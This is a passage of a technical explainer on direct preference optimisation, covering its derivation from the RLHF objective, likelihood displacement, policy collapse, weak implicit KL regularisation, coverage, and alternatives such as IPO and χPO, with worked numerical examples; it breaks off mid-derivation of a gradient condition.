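# How direct preference optimisation can lower the likelihood of both responses, learn surface features and narrow a model's outputs

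## What direct preference optimisation trains a model to do

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training widens the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two responses, relative to the gap in a frozen copy of the model from before training.

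Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons so that it can score responses. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, sampling from it throughout training. DPO trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, using ordinary gradient steps on a classification loss. On a Reddit summarisation task judged by GPT-4, summaries from a DPO-trained model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters.

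The gap between two responses can widen in several ways, including one in which the model becomes less likely to write either response.

### Responses, probabilities and pairs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

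$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y_k is its k-th token, and π is the policy, the usual name for a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Products of this kind are tiny. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the same response is 200 × (−0.223), or about −45. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when the probability of one response falls, the total probability of the others rises by the same amount.

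Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before DPO. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the pretrained model to predict each next token of those responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well. SFT directly raises the log-probability of its training responses and uses no bad examples. In DPO, one copy of the finished SFT model is the starting point of the policy, and a frozen copy is the reference model.

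A preference pair is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, distinguish on-policy pairs, for which the model in training generates the responses and human or AI raters compare them, from off-policy pairs, which come from an existing dataset of responses written by other models or people. Developers currently use both kinds. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, built on-policy pairs for a family of Japanese models. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the SFT model and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them, for most prompts on helpfulness from 1 to 10. They used the best response as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one, and dropped helpfulness pairs whose scores differed by less than 2. The developers of the open Olmo 3 models used off-policy pairs.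 *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of these pairs combined a response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with one from a far smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and that a fixed rule made the larger model's response the chosen one.

DPO is still a regular stage in training open models, though its place in the sequence varies. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. LLM-jp-4 stops after SFT and DPO. The Apertus 1.5 8B checkpoints listed in *Represented but misread* (2026) show DPO after reinforcement learning and before a final alignment stage. Mistral trains its small models with an online variant, in which the current policy generates new pairs throughout training and a reward model ranks them (*Ministral 3*, 2026). Mistral's developers found this clearly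 better than DPO on a fixed dataset.

Cost is one reason people still use the method. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, add that it works where no program can check the answer, and that it leaves a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than SFT alone. The Olmo 3 team had a more specific reason. They report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made their model worse, but the same traces became useful again as chosen responses paired with much weaker rejected ones.

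### From a reward to a loss

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the objective of RLHF. Suppose that a reward r(x, y) scores every response. The policy should earn a high average reward without moving far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. In this formula it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could put all its probability on a single high-reward answer.

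This objective has an exact solution. Some algebra turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*), where Z(x) does not depend on the policy and π\* is the distribution

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β and then normalised. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.2, the better one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, but only 1.5 times as likely at β = 0.5. The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible response.

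The next ingredient is a model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and the rejected response (winner and loser). Equal rewards give the chosen response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

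What remains is a substitution. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels in the subtraction. No reward and no incomputable sum is left, only probabilities that two language models can supply. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π\* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices yields the DPO loss:

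$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio. The margin, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

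DPO uses the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. This supports cameronrwolfe's point in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* that DPO is misunderstood as a way of avoiding reward models. The loss has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. This implicit constraint is much looser than the penalty in the original objective.

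Implementations differ in their choice of β and in whether they adjust for response length. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Liu and colleagues also used 0.5 and summed log-probabilities over the whole response, as in the formula above. Curci and colleagues instead divided each log-ratio by the length of its response.

### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the policy's parameters θ in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the gradient is

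$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, βσ(−m), scales the update. σ(−m) is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Training therefore gives the most weight to wrongly ordered pairs and little to pairs whose order is already clear. The weight never reaches zero, because the loss, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin grows.

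The reference model's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they affect the gradient only through the weight. This weight is important. Rafailov and colleagues tried "unlikelihood" training, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without such a weight. On summarisation it produced gibberish, and one sample consisted largely of the word "when" repeated.

The bracket does not guarantee that the chosen response will become more likely and the rejected one less likely. The same parameters produce both responses, so the push against the rejected response also changes the likelihood of the chosen one, sometimes lowering it by more than the push towards the chosen response raises it.

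### Three outcomes with the same loss

The loss depends on the policy only through the margin, and a margin is a difference. Quite different changes to the two responses can produce the same one. Here are three, for a single pair at β = 0.1:

| What happened | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Both up | +3 | +1 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
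| Both down, rejected faster | −4 | −6 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

In the first case, the policy is 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and about a third as likely to write the rejected one, which is the outcome the method's name suggests. When both rise, the chosen response becomes 20 times as likely and the rejected one 2.7 times. Both can rise because two particular long responses normally hold a tiny share of the total probability, so the other responses need to lose only a little. When both fall, the chosen response becomes 55 times less likely than before training, even though the raters preferred it, and the rejected one becomes about 400 times less likely.

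All three cases lower the loss by the same amount from its starting value of 0.693. The weight in the gradient is also the same, 0.045, so the updates do not become stronger to correct a fall in both likelihoods. The usual training curves, which plot the loss, the margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin, are identical in all three cases. A developer can tell the cases apart only by also recording the log-probability of the chosen responses.

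The joint fall is common in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the tendency of both probabilities to fall towards zero under DPO. Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a drop in the average log-probability of the training set's chosen responses from before training to after, even though the preference loss has gone down. The definition mentions only the chosen responses, but if the log-probability of the chosen response in a pair falls while the margin grows, that of the rejected response must fall further. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance paraphrases of it, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

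### Displacement, collapse and surface features

Two other failures often come up alongside likelihood displacement. One is policy collapse, in which the policy concentrates its probability on a narrow set of outputs, so repeated samples for the same prompt are nearly alike. The other is learning surface features, such as length, formatting or stock phrasing, that can predict which response was chosen without making it better. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, a policy can widen its margins by becoming wordier, and the loss falls just as it would for a real improvement.

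Each of these failures can occur without the others. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on the chosen response has collapsed, even though that response has become more likely. A policy can also shift probability from the chosen response to thousands of equally good paraphrases, which is displacement without loss of variety. A policy that learns to be wordy can make both responses in a pair more likely when both are long.

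These effects can also occur together. Suppose that the chosen responses in a dataset mostly use bullet points and the rejected ones mostly do not. Training might steadily reduce the loss while moving the policy towards a single stock answer in bullet points that appears nowhere in the data. Every chosen response would then be less likely than before, and the policy would have learned the formatting rather than the quality and lost most of its variety.

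## Why the reference model restrains the policy only indirectly

The objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO contains a KL penalty, but DPO training never computes it. Even a rough estimate would require sampling from the policy during training, as RLHF does, and DPO on a fixed dataset generates no responses. For each preference pair, DPO computes a margin from the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model. The loss does not include the policy's probabilities for any other response to the prompt.

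*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the margin to separate out the reference model's part. The margin is β times the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, minus β times the same gap in the reference model. The second term never changes, so the reference model contributes one fixed number to the loss for each pair. Its only other role is as the starting point for training.

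### When the loss alone is enough

Under the right conditions, minimising the DPO loss really does give the policy that the KL-penalised objective would give. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward r, that raters label each pair many times, and that the policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution. If raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss on that pair is

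$$-\,p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and it has its minimum at m = log(p/(1 − p)). Under Bradley–Terry this number equals r(y₁) − r(y₂). Each compared pair therefore fixes the difference between two log-ratios.

If raters compare A with B and B with C, these differences add up to give the difference between A and C. When chains of comparisons link every response to every other, they determine all the log-ratios up to one shared constant. Probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant. The only policy that fits is then π\*, with exactly the trade-off between reward and KL divergence that the original objective prescribes.

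The linking condition is the hard one to meet. Connecting N responses takes at least N − 1 comparisons, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 200 tokens, yet a preference dataset often has one pair per prompt. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that losses of this kind control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either, that there are almost always too few constraints for a unique optimum, and that the KL regularisation then fails. A language model does apply what it learns from one pair to other responses, since they share parameters, but this is extrapolation, and the data cannot correct it where they contain no comparisons.

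### Three responses and one comparison

In a small example of what can go wrong, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Raters chose A over B, and nobody compared C with either.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (never compared) | Log-ratio gap, A minus B | Loss at β = 0.1 | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.2 | ln 10 | 0.585 | 0.31 |
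| Second policy | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | ln 10 | 0.585 | 1.39 |

The first policy moves probability from B to A and leaves C alone. The second produces C almost every time and makes A, the chosen response, ten times less likely than it was under the reference model. Both policies make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same loss, even though the second policy's KL divergence from the reference model is more than four times as large. Their losses would still be equal with a larger β. At β = 0.5, for example, both are 0.275.

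Strictly speaking, the second policy does not break the KL constraint, so DPO does not rule it out on that basis. It is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective at β = 0.1 for a reward that scores C above A by 0.39 and A above B by 0.23. The first policy is the optimum for a reward that scores C below A by 0.06. Both rewards fit the one recorded comparison equally well. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the penalty restricts the policy only once something else has determined that reward.

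### The same loss from a weaker penalty

Pipano and colleagues make the problem formal by changing the starting point of the derivation. They keep the reward but apply the penalty only to S_x, the set of responses that appear in the dataset for prompt x:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

This objective is strange because it lets the policy move any amount of probability among responses outside the data without penalty. The paper's Lemma 1 shows that it still leads to the same DPO loss as the full penalty.

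The proof compares the two responses in a pair at an optimum. Both have positive probability, and shifting a little probability from one to the other must not improve the objective, so the objective's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities must be equal. The derivative for a response y is r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β, and setting it equal for the chosen and rejected responses gives the identity between the reward difference and the margin. Penalty terms for other responses don't appear in these two derivatives, so deleting them doesn't change the identity. The lemma covers a family of divergences, including KL, for which the DPO substitution works.

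Lemma 2 assumes that for each response in the data, some response outside the data has a reward at least as high. In the KL case, every optimum of this weaker objective then gives each response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

This happens because the function t log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, has its minimum at t = 1/e, not at t = 1. This is harmless in a full KL divergence, because lowering one response's probability raises others and the total can't go below zero. When the sum leaves out responses outside the data, the total can go negative, and lowering the remaining responses to 1/e of their reference probabilities reduces the penalty. If a policy keeps a response in the data above that level, moving the excess probability to the best response outside the data reduces the penalty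 without lowering the reward, so the policy was not optimal.

If C is exactly as good as A in the three-response example and B is worse by 0.23, the full penalty at β = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.625, 0.0625 and 0.3125. The partial penalty gives 0.147, 0.015 and 0.838. A is again ten times as likely as B in both cases, and the DPO loss is identical.

Lemma 2's assumption is easy to accept because the data contains only two of the possible responses, and at least one of the others is very likely to be as good. A more serious limitation is that both lemmas describe optima, and neither shows that gradient steps lead to the bad one. They still undercut the common inference that DPO's solutions must stay near the reference model because the derivation began with a KL penalty. Pipano and colleagues use the lemma to choose a divergence with its minimum at t = 1, which gives their alternative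 loss, SquaredPO.

### Labels without noise

The ideal margin discussed so far is finite because raters sometimes disagree. Azar and colleagues (2023) considered the case where they always agree. Their argument, as restated in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024), is that if raters prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1, Bradley–Terry can represent this only by an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives y₂ a probability of zero at any finite β.

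Most pairs in a finite dataset have a single label, which is indistinguishable from perfect agreement. On such a pair, the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. β only changes how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. To reach a margin of 4 at β = 0.1, the policy must multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e⁴⁰. At β = 0.5, it must multiply them by e⁸, or about 3,000. A larger β therefore lets the gradient weight fade after less movement, but as Fisch and colleagues put it, β "cannot alter the final destination".

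RLHF starts from the same labels but does not have the same problem. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues see the learned reward function as an important source of regularisation, which DPO removes. When a separate reward model assigns finite scores, the KL penalty has a finite reward to balance.

To address this, they proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out the general objective behind it, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p), minus a KL penalty. Here p is the probability that raters prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is some non-decreasing function. Choosing Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives the same optimum as DPO if Bradley–Terry holds. That function grows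 without limit as p approaches 1, and raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by 2.3. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so the same step adds only 0.009, and even a unanimous preference can outweigh the penalty only by a limited amount.

The resulting loss is a squared error, with τ in the role of β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}$$

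At τ = 0.1, the target for the log-ratio gap is 5, and the loss penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. Azar and colleagues tested this on a synthetic bandit problem (a toy task with a handful of possible actions), where DPO could overfit but IPO did not. IPO stops the margin from growing without limit, but its loss still depends only on the gap, so the two policies in the table also have the same IPO loss.

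Fisch and colleagues characterise the minimisers of the DPO loss, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. In every global minimiser, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, go to infinity. A policy meets this condition if the probability of every rejected response falls to zero and each chosen response keeps some probability above zero, however small. If the data contain a single pair, with A chosen over B, a policy that writes a third response C 99.9999% of the time, A otherwise and B never is as good a solution as one that always writes A.

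The degenerate minimisers in the corollary exist, but training does not approach them in this toy setting. If each response has its own parameter in an ordinary softmax, the gradient on a pair raises the chosen response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference model in the table, plain gradient descent reaches a log-ratio gap of ln 10 at (0.795, 0.079, 0.126). The chosen response's probability has nearly doubled and C's has fallen. Fisch and colleagues defend the setting as close to practice, since real policies have billions of parameters and far fewer labelled pairs. That supports their claim that the loss leaves the policy free to do many things. But in real models responses share parameters, and this sharing allows a step on A and B to raise C's probability.

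The loss can also fall further by lowering the rejected response's probability than by raising the chosen one's. A probability can't exceed one, so a chosen response that starts at 0.4 can add at most 0.92 to the log-ratio gap by rising, while the rejected response can widen the gap without limit as its probability approaches zero. Cho and colleagues plot the loss for a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and find the lowest values wherever the rejected response's probability is close to zero, regardless of what happens to the chosen one. At β = 0.1, a policy that cuts the chosen response from 0.4 to 0.04 and the rejected one from 0.1 to one in a million has a loss of 0.335, lower than the 0.648 for a policy that raises the chosen response to 0.9 and lowers the rejected one slightly, to 0.09.

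To address this, Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model. They score the responses once, before training, and then train the policy so that the margin on each pair matches the difference between the two scores. This gives each pair a finite target, and the pairs need no preference labels of their own. A more cautious version uses a family of reward models and optimises for the worst case, to guard against errors in any one of them. In practice, this adds a KL term to the loss. Both versions performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data. On biased data, the cautious version in particular did significantly better than DPO and IPO, which suggests that a finite target like IPO's was not enough on its own.

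### When the labels do not follow Bradley–Terry

Without Bradley–Terry, DPO still has an optimum, but the connection to a hidden reward behind the labels is gone. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what takes its place. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l that of rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.3 states that the policy minimising the DPO loss is

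$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The solution is again the reference model reweighted by the exponential of a reward over β, but the reward is now log(π_w/π_l), which measures how much more likely a response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This reward arises because the DPO loss acts as a classifier. Given two responses in an unknown order, the best guess about which was chosen depends on their values of this ratio, and minimising the loss makes the margin reproduce that guess.

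The theorem assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from their two distributions. This is doubtful for pairs that a rater has sorted, since which response is chosen depends on the other one. The assumption fits the Olmo 3 pairs rather well, since the chosen response always comes from the larger of the two Qwen3 models. The ideal DPO policy for such data would be the reference model, reweighted towards text that the large model is more likely to write than the small one. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as likely under the large model as under the small one has its weight multiplied by 1,024. The formula reflects the quality of a response only insofar as larger models write better ones.

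Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_l)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At the optimum, the policy is near the chosen responses, far from the rejected ones and, with weight β, near the reference model. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the rejected-response and reference-model terms cancel and the policy matches the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude from results like this that the quality of the chosen responses sets the limit on what DPO can achieve.

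The KL term in this formula can restore the pull towards the reference model only if the ratio π_w/π_l has a finite value everywhere. For a response that is neither among the chosen responses nor among the rejected ones, the ratio is zero over zero, and the theorem does not determine the response's probability under the policy. If a response appears only among the chosen ones, the ratio is infinite and β makes no difference, as with noiseless labels.

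### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage is the extent to which the training pairs include the responses that the policy might produce. Probabilities add up to one, so, as Cho and colleagues point out, responses outside the data must gain probability whenever the chosen and rejected responses both lose it. They report seeing this shift in their experiments. Pan and colleagues therefore can't be right in general when they claim, in Theorem 4.1, that a gradient step leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. A narrower version of their claim does hold, because if no pair contains a particular good response, DPO has no signal that would single it out and raise its probability.

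Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turn coverage into a number. They study a setting in which both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It equals 1 when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely writes. The data therefore contain little evidence about those responses. It is about 1.5 and 4.6 for the two policies in the table.

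The coverage coefficient matters because of overoptimisation, in which the policy keeps improving according to the estimated reward while its real quality declines. The estimated reward is accurate on average over the responses that the data cover. Huang and colleagues prove that when a policy moves to other responses, the reward's average error can grow with the square root of the coefficient. A sensible penalty would grow with the coefficient too, but KL divergence can grow much more slowly because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio before averaging. If a policy puts half its probability on a response that the reference model writes one time in a million, its KL divergence is about 6 and its coefficient is 250,000. Making that response a thousand times rarer under the reference model raises the KL divergence only to about 10, but multiplies the coefficient by a thousand.

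A second weakness, separate from the missing penalty, is that even an exactly computed KL penalty would be too weak where the preference data give little information about reward. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning theory is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible, so that uncertainty counts against it. With pessimism, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a good result depends only on how well the data cover the policy that one hopes to match, rather than on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

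Huang and colleagues get pessimism by adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. For two distributions it is half the average squared deviation of their ratio from one, which works out at (C^π − 1)/2, so it charges for exactly the quantity that bounds the error. Carrying the new penalty through the DPO derivation changes one function. Where DPO has log t, with t again the policy's probability over the reference model's, their method, χPO, has

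$$\phi(t)=t+\log t$$

The logarithm stays because it keeps every probability above zero, which is necessary for writing the reward in terms of the policy. The method also clips the margin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is around 11 times, up to a constant factor.

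χPO is still a loss on pairs, so it doesn't compute its penalty either. It can, however, tell apart the two policies in the table. Without clipping, the first has a χPO loss of 0.516 and the second 0.581, because the extra term t rewards a chosen response for actually gaining probability.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four responses. The first is decent and worth 0.5, the second is excellent and worth 1, and the third and fourth are worthless. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second and third 0.05 each, and the fourth 0.4. By chance, the second and third never appear in the data. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the values of the second and third responses. Both fit the data equally well, and the learner happens to pick the wrong one.

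At β = 0.1, DPO's policy then puts 94% of its probability on the worthless third response. The decent response drops from 50% to 6% and the fourth from 40% to almost nothing, so every response in the data becomes less likely, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. With the same mistaken reward, χPO gives the third response 26% and raises the decent one to 72%, for an average true reward of about 0.36. A larger β would protect DPO from the mistake, but DPO would then learn too little from the data. Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β avoids both problems as the dataset grows.

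The construction is artificial, with only two candidate rewards and a tie that resolves the wrong way. Huang and colleagues say that the joint fall depends on the restricted set of rewards, which forces the learner to extrapolate to responses it has never encountered. Neural networks also extrapolate to such responses, though in ways that are harder to write down. The guarantee for χPO requires Bradley–Terry labels, bounded implicit rewards and a policy class that contains the right policy. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences follow no reward, for instance because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

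The other way to deal with poor coverage is to collect new data. Online variants of DPO, such as Mistral's, collect comparisons wherever the policy has drifted. Huang and colleagues agree that this reduces overoptimisation, but the continuing feedback costs money and is often impractical to collect.

### What holds DPO back in practice

DPO works in practice, even though its loss permits such bad policies, largely because developers stop training early. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, takes small steps and usually uses each pair only once or a few times, so the policy stays near the reference model.

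The best evidence comes from longer training runs. Huang et al. and Pipano et al. both used DPO to train models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and had versions of GPT-4 judge the results. Huang et al. measured win rates against a baseline and Pipano et al. measured them against the reference model, so the rows can be compared only by their trends.

| DPO run | Win rate after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
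|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Pythia 1B, β = 0.05 | 55.8% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, Pythia 1B, β = 0.005 | 14.7% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Pipano and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, β = 0.01 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |

An epoch is one pass through the data. In all three rows, more training made the summaries worse. Huang and colleagues tracked a two-epoch DPO run more closely and found that performance peaked after about half an epoch, then declined. At β = 0.05, χPO scored 56.5% after one epoch, 56.1% after two and 48.0% after four. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence than DPO did at the same β.

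β clearly matters within a limited run. Cutting it tenfold took Huang and colleagues' model from 55.8% to 14.7% after one epoch. This is compatible with Fisch and colleagues' result that β leaves the end point unchanged, since a smaller β lets the policy travel further before the gradient fades. But β doesn't fix the distance by itself. Llama 3 at β = 0.01 was still slightly ahead of its reference model after one epoch, in a setup with a different model and with low-rank adaptation, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters.

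Pipano and colleagues also looked for signs that the policy was being pulled back towards the reference model. They took the chosen responses that had become less likely during the first epoch and followed them through the next three. For Llama 3 on TL;DR, 99.63% fell further in every epoch, so there was practically no recovery. This steady decline was much less common for Qwen2 0.5B, a much smaller model, on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the figure was 36%.

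There is less evidence for small learning rates. They are commonly used, and smaller steps plausibly keep the policy closer to its starting point. But Pipano and colleagues used the same rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, in all their runs, and Huang and colleagues' comparison varied only β and the number of epochs. Their experiments, on one summarisation dataset, support stopping early and avoiding a very small β. The training loss is not enough to decide when to stop, because it can keep falling long after the summaries start to get worse.

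## How one training step can lower both responses

The DPO loss permits policies that make the chosen response less likely, but whether training reaches one depends on the gradient steps. In the simplest kind of model, gradient steps on a single pair can't produce such a policy.

### A pair whose chosen response cannot fall

Suppose both responses are one token long and the model has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus a quantity shared by all tokens. As with responses A, B and C in the previous section, a DPO step raises the chosen token's logit by an amount a, lowers the rejected token's by a and leaves the others unchanged.

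When a is small, the chosen token's log-probability changes by a(1 − π_w + π_l) and the rejected token's by −a(1 + π_w − π_l), where π_w and π_l are their current probabilities. Both terms in brackets are positive, so the chosen token's probability always rises and the rejected token's always falls. For example, if the chosen token has probability 0.1, the rejected token 0.6 and all other tokens together 0.3, a step with a = 0.5 changes these to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

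The result carries over to long responses if the model works like a giant lookup table, with separate logits for every possible context. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for this case. At each position of the chosen response, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token v is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y_{w,t}]-\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{w,<t})\big)$$

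The indicator is 1 for the token that the chosen response contains and 0 for all others, so a step raises that token's logit and lowers the rest. If the two responses start with the same words, their effects on the logits cancel exactly over those words. The first token on which they differ then behaves like the one-token pair above, so no part of the chosen response loses probability.

When each prompt has one pair, both responses can become less likely together only if the model computes many different logits from the same parameters, as every neural language model does.

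### The condition on the two gradients

Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the gradient of the rejected response's. Each points in the direction that raises its own response fastest. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by ηc(g_w − g_l), where c = βσ(−m) is the weight of the pair. To first order, the change in a log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

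$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx \eta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

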